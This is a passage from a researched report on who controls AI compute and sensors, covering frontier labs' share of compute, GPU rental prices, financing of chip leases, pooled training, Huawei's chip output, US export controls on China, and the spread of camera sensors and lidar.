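Epoch AI illustrates the limit with an example in which two leading labs start with 20% of the world's compute, close to what OpenAI and Anthropic had. The labs' compute quadruples every year while the world's triples. The table shows the calculation, with the world's starting stock set to 100.

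| Year | World | Two labs | Everyone else | Labs' share | Growth for everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 20 | 80 | 20% | |
| 1 | 300 | 80 | 220 | 27% | 2.8x |
| 2 | 900 | 320 | 580 | 36% | 2.6x |
| 3 | 2,700 | 1,280 | 1,420 | 47% | 2.4x |
| 4 | 8,100 | 5,120 | 2,980 | 63% | 2.1x |
| 5 | 24,300 | 20,480 | 3,820 | 84% | 1.3x |

After five years, everyone else has 48 times as much compute as at the start, but their share has fallen from 80% to 16% and their compute is barely growing. In the sixth year the labs would need more compute than exists, so their growth would have to slow before then.

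The limit may come sooner, because the world's stock of AI compute grew only 2.6x in the year to mid-2026. At that rate, labs that kept quadrupling their compute each year would hold 80% of the stock in a little over three years instead of almost five. The amount of compute added by quarterly chip sales has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024, down from roughly 6x in 2023. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a pause before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

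Once the labs hold most of the supply, they can keep quadrupling their compute each year only if the industry's total supply quadruples too. If a dollar buys 49% more compute each year, as it did from 2023 to 2025, spending would have to grow about 2.7x a year. Epoch AI projects that the hyperscalers' capital spending will be $770 billion in 2026 and over $1 trillion in 2027. Three more years of growth at 2.7x would bring that spending to about $20 trillion a year, roughly a fifth of today's world economy. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reported that the hyperscalers' capital spending was already on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter.

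The labs are still increasing their spending. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to data that Epoch AI published in November. It had reportedly spent about $3 billion in the first quarter and $6 billion in the second, and only $433 million in all of 2023. Its spending has grown about 4x a year, compared with 3x for OpenAI, which planned to spend about $50 billion in 2026. Rental prices also rose in 2026, so some of the extra money went to higher prices rather than more chips.

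OpenAI and Anthropic are taking a growing share of the world's compute, which points to concentration. But the competition between them also appears to be getting closer. Anthropic had about 54% as much compute as OpenAI at the end of 2024 and 68% a year later.

### What it costs to rent

Chip rental prices rose in 2026, even for old models. *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026), an article on iXBT, cites data from the price tracker Silicon Data showing that the price of an H100 rose from just under $2 an hour in January to nearly $3 in August. The newer B200 rose from just under $5 to between $5.50 and $5.80.

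Another data provider, Ornn, found a much steeper rise for the newer chip. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports Ornn's figures via Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm with a stake in the AI boom. Since January, they show rises of 120% for the B200, 160% for the H200 and 35% for the H100. The two sources agree on little more than the direction, and they may cover different months and kinds of contract.

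Even the six-year-old A100 costs more to rent than it did at the start of 2026. Chips normally get cheaper as they age, so buyers with small budgets can afford them once the leaders have moved on. But in 2026 demand was so strong that owners of old chips could charge more to rent them out, even though chipmakers were still selling better ones.

Prices also depend on when a customer signed and for how long. The first column of prices below comes from SemiAnalysis surveys of three-year contracts, which Epoch AI cites. The second comes from Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*, which reports the prices that the cloud company Nebius gave customers who rent without a long commitment.

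| Chip | Three-year contract, August 2025 | On demand at Nebius, October 2026 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | $1.30 an hour | $4.50 an hour | 3.5 |
| H200 | $1.60 | $5.40 | 3.4 |
| B200 (contract price is for the GB200) | $3.30 | $8.50 | 2.6 |
| B300 (contract price is for the GB300) | $3.96 | $9.50 | 2.4 |

Part of the difference reflects a general rise in prices between the two dates, and Nebius may charge more than its competitors. But a newcomer still pays more than a company that signed a three-year contract in August 2025 and kept the old price.

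A training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the size of the largest known, would take about 350 million chip-hours on H100s running at 40% of a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. That would cost about $450 million at the contract price and $1.6 billion at the on-demand price, though it is doubtful that anyone could rent that many chips on demand.

### Who gets the contracts

The largest tenants now rent whole data centres. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, SpaceXAI's first large data centre, and part of its second, for up to $15 billion a year. That is more than twice what Anthropic spent on compute in 2025. Colossus 1 holds about 300,000 H100-equivalents, roughly half of what SpaceXAI was using at the end of 2025. SpaceXAI has its own frontier lab but rented much of its hardware to a competitor, presumably because the competitor could earn more with it.

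The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* gives some idea of the total, although such deals run for years and the compute arrives gradually. In 2025, for example, Meta agreed to rent compute from CoreWeave, Google, Oracle and Nebius for a reported total of about $47 billion. CoreWeave's accounts imply that in early 2026 Meta was spending at most a third of the annual amount it will eventually spend with CoreWeave.

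A young company needs someone to accept the risk that it won't be able to pay for this much hardware. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes how Anthropic is getting more than a gigawatt of TPUs without buying them. A company set up for the purpose is borrowing $34.5 billion from investors, buying the machines in stages and leasing them to Anthropic for five years. The lease payments repay the investors. Broadcom, which makes money when more TPUs are sold, promises to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stops paying.

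Investors earn 5.75% interest on $24 billion of the debt that Broadcom backs and 8.5% on the $4.5 billion that it doesn't. On $24 billion, that difference is $660 million a year. Broadcom's backing probably accounts for only part of it, because the investors who have that backing are also first in line for repayment. A small developer is unlikely to get such backing from a chip supplier, so it would have to pay more for a loan or do without one.

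The arrangement also lets Broadcom take over the lease or arrange a sale of the machines if Anthropic runs into trouble. Anthropic decides what the machines run as long as it pays, and after that Broadcom, its supplier, does. Anthropic's control of its compute therefore depends more on keeping up its payments than on who formally owns the chips.

Cloud companies seldom say how many customers they turn away, so the evidence is indirect. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that even record capital spending doesn't buy enough compute to meet demand. At CoreWeave, two customers accounted for 65% of revenue in the first quarter of 2026, and no other customer accounted for more than 10%. Epoch AI is almost certain that the two were Microsoft and OpenAI. When capacity is short, a cloud company has good reason to favor a customer that rents a whole building for years over one that wants eight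 chips for a month. The small customer may still get its chips, but at the on-demand price and with no guarantee of getting more.

### Pooling chips over the internet

People who can't rent a large cluster could combine the chips they already have. In one of the largest attempts, Covenant-72B in March 2026, participants connected over the internet trained a model with 72 billion parameters on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so the run used roughly 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP. That is eight times as much as INTELLECT-1, a pooled run that the company Prime Intellect organised in 2024, but about a thousandth of the largest known run by a single developer.

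Slow connections are the main obstacle. In ordinary training, each group of chips works on different data, and all of them exchange their results after every step to keep their copies of the model identical. A model with 72 billion parameters at two bytes each requires sending at least 144 gigabytes per exchange. Over an internet connection of 100 megabits a second, that takes 3.2 hours, so the exchanges alone would take more than three and a half years for 10,000 steps.

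Participants can avoid much of this delay by training separately for many steps and then sharing only the combined change, in compressed form. If they share once every 100 steps and compress the data twentyfold, the average delay falls from 3.2 hours to about six seconds per step. But the copies of the model diverge between exchanges, so the model may learn less from the same amount of compute, and this loss tends to grow as more participants join. Organisers who accept strangers must also check for useless or harmful updates. Companies that train a model across several data centres have the same communication problem, but they can pay for much faster links.

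Most home computers have too little memory to join pooled training of large models. Training commonly takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, because a chip has to store more than the model itself. A model with 72 billion parameters therefore needs over a terabyte, while the best gaming card has 32 gigabytes. Participants could divide the model among many cards, but they would have to exchange data several times within each training step. Such training mostly combines small clusters of data-centre chips, whose owners could also have rented them out.

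A training run the size of Covenant-72B would take about 330,000 H100-hours, which would cost about $1.5 million at Nebius's on-demand price. Pooling is useful to groups that have chips but little money, or that don't want to depend on a cloud company. It doesn't yet let them train models near the frontier.

### What a university can afford

A university department that rents its chips pays the full increase in rental prices. In January 2026, a $100,000 grant bought about 50,000 hours on an H100 at the market rate, enough to run almost six chips for a year. By August it bought about 33,000 hours, enough to run fewer than four. A single training run that used all 33,000 hours would have about 5 × 10²² FLOP of compute, a ten-thousandth of the largest known run. That is enough to adapt an existing open-weight model or train a small one from scratch.

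Universities that own chips can offer them to their researchers for less than commercial platforms charge. *Index consolidates, H200 rental spot budget anchored at 134,000*, from the market information service SMM, reports that one university in north-western China charged 1.2 yuan an hour for an RTX 4090, while a commercial platform charged 1.92 yuan. SMM warns against comparing the two prices directly, because the university's price reflects subsidies and different costs. The RTX 4090 also has too little memory for most leading open-weight models.

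OpenAI had nearly 900,000 H100-equivalents for research and training at the end of 2025. A university would pay roughly $24 million a year to rent a thousandth of that, about 900 H100s, at the August rate.

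## How AI chips are distributed among countries

A chip can be located in one country, owned by a company from a second and used by a customer from a third. Oracle, an American company, has a data centre on the Indonesian island of Batam. *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, an analysis in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, lists it among sites whose tenants are probably Chinese. The chips there would count as Indonesian by location, American by owner and probably Chinese by user.

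Besides the tenant and the owner, two governments have some control over AI chips rented out abroad. The host government has authority over the building, and the American government can intervene because its export rules still apply to the chips abroad. In early November 2026, Oracle cancelled a reported five-year lease of 100,000 chips to the Chinese company Tencent after US officials expressed concern.

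Databases of AI chips can sort them by owner or by location. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* lists chips by the company that owns them and doesn't record where they are. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) maps large clusters by location, but notes that a cluster's location doesn't determine who uses it.

### From customs records to chips

The newest attempt to locate the world's AI chips is a database that Epoch AI updated on 12 November 2026. It combines customs records with data on domestic production, which customs records don't cover. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the AI compute supplied since 2022 has ended up in the United States, about 10% in China (including the chips China makes itself), and about 18% in all other countries combined.

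Customs officers record the value of goods, not their computing power, so any estimate of computing power from customs data needs several conversions. Suppose a country imports $4 billion of servers in a year, and an analyst judges that three-quarters of that was spent on AI servers. If AI servers cost $50,000 per chip, the country received 60,000 chips. If each chip is worth two H100s, the total is 120,000 H100-equivalents. But if AI servers were only half of the imports, the estimate falls to 80,000.

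The share of AI goods is hard to judge because customs codes are broad. The Federal Reserve (2026) notes that most international trade data are broken down only to six-digit product codes, which mix AI products with others. The World Trade Organization's list of AI-related goods has roughly 100 of these product lines, and many of the goods in them are unrelated to AI.

Trade data can attribute chips to the wrong country when they are re-exported. OEC's *AI Infrastructure Trade Flows* (2026), an automated report from a trade-data site, adds up imports under the trade code for processors and controllers. In its 2023 figures, Hong Kong is the largest importer and the United States accounts for only 4.9% of imports. But Hong Kong re-exports most of these goods, and the code also covers processors for ordinary devices. American companies also import many of their AI chips already built into servers,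 which have a different code.

Import totals that don't subtract re-exports can count the same chip in two countries. Nvidia's H200, which Washington lets some Chinese companies buy, is an example. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* describes terms under which a factory in Taiwan makes the chip, Nvidia ships it to the United States for inspection, and it then goes to China.

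Subtracting re-exports works only if both countries record the trade the same way. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the mismatch consistent with smuggling.

The American share of new compute seems to be rising. It was 60% to 63% a year from 2022 to 2024, about 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026, according to Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that relays Epoch AI's data. Other countries still received more compute in 2025 than the year before. If the world's additions grew 2.5x, as they have on average since 2024, additions outside the United States grew about 1.8x.

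By the newsletter's figures, China received 18% of the world's AI chips but less than 10% of the compute. The average AI chip that went to China was therefore at most about half as fast as the average chip that went elsewhere.

### What Huawei can make

Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that it will make 1.5 million of them in 2026, against 5.9 million for Nvidia. Huawei's chips are also much slower, so its estimated output is 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million. At the most favourable end of the estimate, the figure is 6%. Other Chinese companies, such as Cambricon, also make AI chips, so China's total output is somewhat higher.

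Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, has about half the 8-bit speed of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030, but the ratio between their speeds will grow because Nvidia's chips are improving so quickly. Nvidia's B300 is 6.75 times as fast as the Ascend 950 at 4-bit arithmetic, and Epoch AI expects Nvidia's best chip to be about 17.5 times as fast as Huawei's best in 2027.

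The gap between Nvidia's and Huawei's chips is smaller per dollar than per chip. If the version of Huawei's Ascend 950 with high-bandwidth memory costs $20,000, as Epoch AI guesses, a dollar spent on Nvidia's B300 buys about 3.4 times as much arithmetic as a dollar spent on the Ascend, but the same memory bandwidth. Bandwidth is often the limit when running finished models, so Huawei's chips may be much better value for that work than their peak speed suggests. But Nvidia's software is more mature, which lets customers use more of each chip's speed.

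Memory also limits how many chips Huawei can build. High-bandwidth memory sits beside the processor and feeds it data, and Chinese factories make very little of this memory. Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 groups Huawei's chips by the memory they use.

| Memory in the chip | Chips in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary memory with lower bandwidth | 750,000 |
| Foreign high-bandwidth memory, stockpiled or smuggled | 510,000 |
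| Chinese high-bandwidth memory | 240,000 |

Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its stockpile of foreign high-bandwidth memory this year. Chinese production of this memory is growing, and by 2028 Nvidia should have only 11 times as much of it as Huawei, down from 73 times in 2026. But Nvidia will by then get about nine times as much compute as Huawei from each gigabyte, up from almost three times today. Multiplying the two 2028 ratios gives about 100, so Huawei would produce around 1% as much compute as Nvidia if it used only Chinese memory. If Huawei also used smuggled memory equal to ten times its Chinese supply, that share would rise to about 11%.

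A chip's speed depends largely on how small its transistors are. US export controls keep the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, out of China. Huawei's manufacturer, SMIC, fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, while TSMC in Taiwan will fit about 224 million for Nvidia's Rubin chips. Huawei plans to compensate by putting more silicon into each package, but larger pieces of silicon are more likely to contain a defect, and each failed package wastes more silicon.

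Huawei also links more chips together with fast connections, 384 in its CloudMatrix system compared with 72 in Nvidia's standard rack. Epoch AI regards this as the area where Huawei competes best. Huawei also wants to stack layers of circuits, but the first Ascend chip built this way is due in 2030. Nvidia reportedly plans to stack its own, denser layers in 2028.

### Horinger and Colossus 2

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a data centre in Inner Mongolia that runs on Huawei's chips. It has the computing power of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips and cost an estimated $6.4 billion. Its computers draw 170 megawatts. The largest American site, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has the computing power of roughly 1.2 million H100s, about 14 times as much. At its estimated 2026 output, Nvidia would make enough chips to match Horinger's computing power every 31 hours.

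Epoch AI worked out Horinger's size largely from satellite images. Cooling equipment indicates how much heat a building can remove and therefore how much power its computers use. Blurred fans, water vapour and parked cars suggest that a building is running. The first building opened in June 2025 with about 19,000 H100-equivalents, and two more brought the total to 81,000 by August 2026.

Such figures depend on many assumptions, as the forecast for a further building shows. According to local reports, the building can hold 100,000 chips. Epoch AI assumes that these will be Ascend 950s, each equivalent to about half an H100, and that about 76% of the space will be in use, the reported rate in the surrounding district. On these assumptions, the building would add about 37,000 H100-equivalents and bring the site's total to 141,000 in early 2028.

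Horinger uses about twice as much power per unit of compute as OpenAI does. It gets about 480 H100-equivalents from each megawatt, whereas OpenAI got about 900 at the end of 2025. China has plenty of generating capacity, so this inefficiency may matter less there than it would in the United States.

Chinese companies can also use far larger clusters abroad. ChinaTalk calculates from Epoch AI's data that sites in Johor (southern Malaysia) and on Batam added about 700,000 H100-equivalents between January and October 2026. That is more than eight times Horinger's compute, and the tenants are probably Chinese. Three sites in Johor account for about 94% of the foreign compute that Epoch AI tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants.

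### Different answers for China's total

Estimates of China's compute range from about one million H100-equivalents to several million, mostly because they count different things. The lowest, from Epoch AI, covers chips that Chinese companies own, excluding smuggled ones. By that count, these companies owned just over 5% of the world's roughly 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought another 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by then, with a median of 660,000.

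With the median included, Epoch AI's figure for China was about 1.7 million. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives about 2.8 million because it adds the chips that Chinese companies use remotely in other countries. In April, ChinaTalk said this remote access made up more than a third of China's compute. Subtracting a third from 2.8 million leaves just under 1.9 million inside the country, which is close to Epoch AI's figure.

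ChinaTalk got the 2.8 million figure in two ways, by adding up supplies of chips and by estimating how much compute China's AI models would need. The agreement is encouraging, but ChinaTalk claims only that the number is right to within an order of magnitude.

| What the estimate counts | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Chips that Chinese companies own, without smuggled ones (Epoch AI, end of 2025) | Just over 1 million |
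| The same with the median estimate of smuggled chips | About 1.7 million |
| Chips in China and chips used remotely abroad (ChinaTalk) | About 2.8 million |

In ChinaTalk's newer model, remote access accounts for only about a fifth of China's compute in November 2026. Rented clusters large enough to train leading models make up about 1.2 million H100-equivalents. If those clusters are nearly all of what Chinese companies rent, China's total would be around 6 million. ChinaTalk calls the numbers illustrative, and the increase from 2.8 million in little more than half a year probably reflects the change of method as much as any new chips.

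Rented chips matter more for training leading models than their one-fifth share suggests, because they are in larger clusters than most of China's domestic chips. ChinaTalk puts the rented share at a third among clusters that China could use for such training. It also cites an analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, who found signs that six leading models from four Chinese developers used Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Those developers could only have rented or smuggled the chips.

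### What the United States allows

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. The rules depend on the customer as well as the destination. Under guidance from BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls, sellers need a licence to supply these chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or certain other restricted countries, wherever the chips will be located.

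In January 2026 BIS began considering export licence applications for the H200 and similar chips case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them. The rule, published in the Federal Register, limits shipments of a product to China and Macau to 50% of the amount shipped to American customers for use in the United States. Sellers must certify that the exports won't take manufacturing capacity away from American buyers, and Chinese buyers must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. An independent American laboratory tests the chips, and the importer pays a 25% tariff when they enter the United States on their way to China, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026).

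A Chinese company could still avoid these limits by renting newer chips abroad. BIS had long advised cloud companies that selling computing capacity wasn't an export, since the customer receives no chip. It reversed that position in an interim rule released on 16 November 2026. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a supplier now needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a foreign data centre that gives companies from China or another restricted country access to more than a set amount of processing power. ChinaTalk converts the threshold to about 760 H100s, less than 1% of Horinger.

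The requirement also covers chips already in place, so a foreign data centre needs a licence to start renting them to a Chinese company. Data centres with such customers have 90 days to get one. The rule took effect on 19 November, and BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027.

Companies in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need licences for advanced AI chips. The Korea Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) reports that the US government sees a higher than normal risk that chips sent to these countries will end up in China. Buyers headquartered in the US are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments monthly. The rules have become simpler for most other countries because BIS withdrew the Biden administration's worldwide licensing rule, which it had already stopped enforcing.

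The new rule has some large gaps. As written, it doesn't apply to data centres inside the United States, so a Chinese company could rent chips in Virginia, although ChinaTalk expects officials to clarify this. It also exempts compute used only to recommend products or posts. DayOne, which operates the two largest Johor sites, gets 69% of its revenue from a company that ChinaTalk believes is ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. To apply this exemption, officials would need to find out which chips ByteDance uses to recommend videos and which it uses to train language models.

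The legal basis is uncertain too. *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), an analysis by the American law firm WilmerHale, notes that BIS had asked Congress for a law giving it power over remote access. A company that loses business could argue that Congress never gave BIS this power.

### H200s in Hong Kong

China has bought few Nvidia H200 chips since January, mainly because of its own government. In May, Khaleej Times' *US clears Nvidia's H200 chip sales to 10 China firms* (2026) reported that the US government had approved about ten Chinese buyers for up to 75,000 chips each, but none had received any. Chinese companies had held back from buying after guidance from the Chinese government.

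Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed products to China, including the H200 and related chips, in the quarter that ended on 25 October. Several large Chinese internet companies reportedly received about 10,000 H200s each. On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that the company was no longer shipping these products to China and had left them out of its sales forecast. Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* reports that she gave no reason.

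About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing hadn't approved large-scale imports. The H200 has the same peak speed as the H100, so these chips equal about two-thirds of Huawei's output for 2026 in total peak speed.

On 20 November, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy under US licence, and that Chinese companies had ordered few of them (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

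The US government has been less willing to let Chinese companies install the same chip abroad. ByteDance and Alibaba applied to put 1.12 million H200s in their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, according to ChinaTalk. BIS returned the applications without a decision. Approval would have roughly doubled the compute that Chinese companies have outside China.

### Do export controls slow China down?

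Supporters of controls argue that American chips would add substantially to China's own production. In January CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, calculated that the new policy could give China the equivalent of nearly 900,000 H200s. IFP, another think tank, estimated that China could get up to a million chips, with about four times the computing power of the AI chips it could make that year.

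IFP's comparison implies that China would make the equivalent of about 250,000 H200s in 2026, far below Epoch AI's later estimate of 880,000 H100-equivalents for Huawei alone. Foreign and lower-bandwidth memory may explain much of the difference, since Huawei could make only 240,000 chips with Chinese high-bandwidth memory. By Epoch AI's estimate, a million H200s would roughly double China's new supply, which is still a large boost but much smaller than IFP expected.

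ChinaTalk, which supports the rule on remote access, estimates how long the rule would delay China in reaching a given level of compute. By the end of 2028, the delay would be a little over a month for every tenth of China's rented compute that the rule stops. A six-month delay, the figure in the article's title, would therefore require the rule to stop more than half of that compute. Licences, exemptions and front companies could all keep it from stopping that much.

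The delay in AI performance would probably be shorter than the delay in compute. Chinese open-weight models trail the leading models by only months, partly because of distillation, but their developers would still need chips to run them for millions of customers.

Opponents reply that export controls create the competitor they are meant to hold back. Nvidia once had about 95% of China's market for advanced chips. After Washington restricted its sales, Chinese companies had to look elsewhere, and Tom's Hardware reports that they stepped up work on their own chips. Some American officials therefore concluded that selling China the H200, while withholding newer chips, could slow its drive to make its own. Nvidia, which stood to gain billions of dollars, lobbied for the same policy.

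CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* also argued against the Biden administration's worldwide rule, warning that countries short of American chips might turn to rival chips and software, and to open models, supplied mainly by China. Malaysia, for example, had been on course to become the world's third-largest location for data centres by 2026. Much of this objection no longer applies now that the rule has been withdrawn, but some of it applies to the new licence requirement for Malaysia and four other countries.

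The effect of US export controls on Chinese chip production depends on what they restrict. A ban on Nvidia's chips gives Huawei customers it might not otherwise have won. Controls on lithography machines and high-bandwidth memory limit how many chips Huawei can make. Memory is the tighter limit at present, so more demand for Huawei's chips can't raise its output much in the next two years. That demand does give Chinese memory makers a strong reason to expand, but the effect will show mainly towards 2030.

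Beijing's reluctance to allow imports of the H200 counts against the argument that sales would weaken China's drive to make its own chips. China received permission to buy the H200 and mostly declined, even though its companies were short of compute. Perhaps earlier bans had already persuaded Beijing that it couldn't rely on American suppliers, in which case opponents of the bans were right about their effect, but allowing sales came too late to reverse it. China also has its own reasons to want domestic chips. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to disruptions in the semiconductor supply chain as the United States.

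So far, the evidence suggests that export controls slow the spread of compute to China. Huawei's output is growing, from 800,000 chips in 2025 to 1.5 million in 2026, but it is still a small fraction of Nvidia's and will probably remain so through 2028. No one knows how many chips Huawei would have made without the controls. If Huawei or another Chinese company eventually sells competitive chips around the world, the controls may have helped spread AI capability by creating a second supplier.

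### Computing paid for by governments

China's government also tries to increase the compute available to its developers and to share it out. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) describes a National Integrated Computing Network meant to pool resources across public and private data centres. Local governments have set up AI laboratories and pilot zones, and a state-led fund has $8.2 billion for AI start-ups.

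These sums are small beside private spending. The fund is about 1% of what the five American hyperscalers are expected to invest in 2026. If it all went to data centres at Horinger's cost, it would buy about 104,000 H100-equivalents, or 9% of Colossus 2's total. RAND attributes most of China's AI growth to private companies and considers some of the state's support wasteful, including the way it allocates chips among companies. Pooling chips in a network could reduce that waste by putting idle ones to use, but it can't supply the high-bandwidth memory that China lacks.

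Britain, Germany and Japan have long records in public supercomputing, but *Trends in AI Supercomputers* finds that they now play only marginal roles in AI supercomputers because large American companies have built so many more. A government that wanted 1% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025 would have needed about 200,000 H100-equivalents. At Horinger's cost, that is about $16 billion, though a country that can buy Nvidia's chips would pay less. The world's stock has recently been growing 2.6x a year, so if the government bought no more, its share would fall to about 0.4% within a year.

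## How widely sensors have spread

Sensors cost far less than clusters of AI chips, and the cheapest kinds have reached billions of people. Who benefits from a sensor depends on who controls it as well as on its price. People who buy a phone, car or robot get whatever camera sensors or lidar, which measures distance with laser light, it contains. Specialist operators run most high-resolution satellites and DNA sequencers, and everybody else gets the images or DNA readings only if the operator sells or publishes them.

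### Cameras

An image sensor is a chip covered with a grid of light-sensitive cells. Each cell turns light into an electric charge, and the chip converts the charges into the numbers that make up an image. Global Market Insights, a market research firm, estimates that manufacturers sold 8.1 billion image sensors worth $25.6 billion in 2025, or about $3 each. The unit figure looks plausible. Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *CMOS Image Sensor Market to Reach More than $30B by 2030* reports that Yole Group, another research firm, counted 6.57 billion camera modules (sensors with their lenses and housings) shipped in 2023. If a module lasts three years on average, about 20 billion are in use, or more than two for every person.

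TechInsights' *Market Data* (2025) reports that the average price of a smartphone sensor rose in the third quarter of 2025 because phone makers chose larger, higher-resolution sensors. Outside phones, prices are probably falling. Global Market Insights expects sales of 27.5 billion sensors worth $54.6 billion in 2035, or about $2 each, so most of the additional sensors would have to be cheap.

Very few companies make most of these sensors. *Sony Extends its Leading Position as China Overtakes South Korea* (Knoll, 2026) reports Yole's estimate that Sony earned about half of the industry's revenue in 2025, and 57% in mobile devices. TechInsights puts Sony's smartphone share above 60% in the third quarter. Sony does best in premium phones, so its share of units is probably lower. Samsung comes second, but Chinese companies together now earn more than South Korean ones. Two Chinese companies,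 SmartSens and Omnivision, lead the fragmented market for security camera sensors.

Demand for AI chips also affects camera sensors. SK Hynix has been shrinking its sensor business to focus on memory, and Knoll notes that expensive memory could raise the price of sensors. Sensors cost $3 each, so even a large increase would stop few people from buying a camera.

Sony's position gives it some power over the price and supply of camera sensors but very little over how people use them, since anyone who buys a phone can photograph almost anything and send the pictures to anyone. Camera sensors are therefore the clearest case of a technology that nearly everybody uses, even though only a few companies make it.

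### Lidar

A lidar sends out pulses of laser light and times their echoes. Light travels 300 metres in a microsecond, so an echo that arrives after one microsecond comes from an object 150 metres away. Thousands of such measurements in different directions give a three-dimensional picture of the surroundings, even in the dark.

Lidar prices have fallen about thirtyfold in eleven years. The American company Velodyne announced a small model for $7,999 in 2014 (LIDAR Magazine, *Velodyne Introduces 3D Real-time Lidar Puck At $7,999*) and later halved the price (The Drive, *Velodyne just cut the price of its most popular lidar sensor*). The more recent prices below are averages for Hesai, the Chinese company that sells the most lidars, converted at 7 yuan to the dollar.

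| Lidar | Price |
|---|---|
| Velodyne Puck, 2014 | $7,999 |
| Hesai average, 2024 | $560 |
| Hesai average, 2025 | $263 |
| Hesai average, third quarter of 2026 | $210 at most |

The average prices for 2024 and 2025 are Hesai's product revenue divided by the number of lidars it shipped, which was 501,889 in 2024 and 1,620,406 in 2025 (Hesai, 2026). The 2026 figure is an upper limit because it divides the company's entire revenue, including sales of robot parts, by the 729,673 lidars reported in IT之家's *禾赛科技 2026 财年第三季度归母净利润 8079 万元，同比增长 13.7%* (2026). Some of the fall since 2024 may come from customers switching to simpler models rather than from price cuts on the same device.

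The price of lidar fell about 27% a year from 2014 to 2025, while the price of a fixed amount of AI computing speed fell about 33% a year between 2023 and 2025. The lidar figure leaves out considerable improvements in quality. The Puck had 16 laser channels, the separate lines along which a lidar scans. According to *LiDAR (Automotive, Pan-Robotics, etc.) Application Research Report, 2025-2026*, mainstream products have moved from 128 or 192 channels towards higher numbers, and Hesai's best model has 1,440.

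If a lidar's channels are spread evenly over a vertical angle of 25 degrees, the lines from a 16-channel model are 2.7 metres apart at 100 metres, so a child 1.2 metres tall could stand between two of them undetected. With 128 channels, the lines are 34 centimetres apart and three or four hit the child. With 1,440 channels, they are 3 centimetres apart and about 40 do. The best lidar, with 1,440 channels, gives a much more detailed picture, but the common 128-channel lidar already detects the child.

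The price gap between the best and cheapest lidars is also modest by the standards of AI hardware. China Insights Consultancy's *Industry Report on Global LiDAR Industry* (2025) gives a range of $200 to $8,000, so a university laboratory could afford even the most expensive. A richer company can put lidars on more vehicles, but it gains little by putting a thousand on one robot. A thousand more chips, by contrast, can make a single training run much larger.

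### Who has bought them

Most lidars are in ordinary cars in China. ChinaEVHome's *Hesai Leads Global ADAS LiDAR Shipments as China Suppliers Take 95% Share* (2026) reports Yole's count of 3.7 million lidars for passenger cars worldwide in 2025, in a market worth just over $1 billion. That implies about $270 each, close to Hesai's average price. China Daily cites another firm's count of 3.24 million lidars fitted as standard in Chinese passenger cars that year. If the two counts are comparable, China accounted for 88% of the total, leaving fewer than half a million for the rest of the world.

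Even in China, most new cars don't have one. China Daily's source puts the share that do above 20% in 2025, while the application research report gives 18.5% for December, a record. The two probably define the rate differently, but about one new car in five seems a safe estimate.

Robots are a smaller market that is growing faster. Hesai shipped 239,273 lidars for robots and driverless vehicles in 2025, about five times as many as in 2024. Its Chinese competitor RoboSense shipped about 303,000 for robots, 221,200 of them in the last three months of the year, according to TechNode's *RoboSense posts first quarterly profit as robotics business leads 2025 growth* (2026). RoboSense's robotics revenue in that quarter came to about $224 per lidar. Hesai has orders for more than 10 million lidars from makers of robotic lawn mowers. If it delivers them all, that will be far more than the world's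 carmakers installed in 2025.

Shipments are a poor guide to the number of owners, though. A million lidars in family cars have close to a million owners, whereas a single taxi company could own tens of thousands. Shipments also don't show how many units are still in use, but this matters less for lidar than for older technologies because most lidars are only a year or two old.

### From a driverless race to ordinary cars

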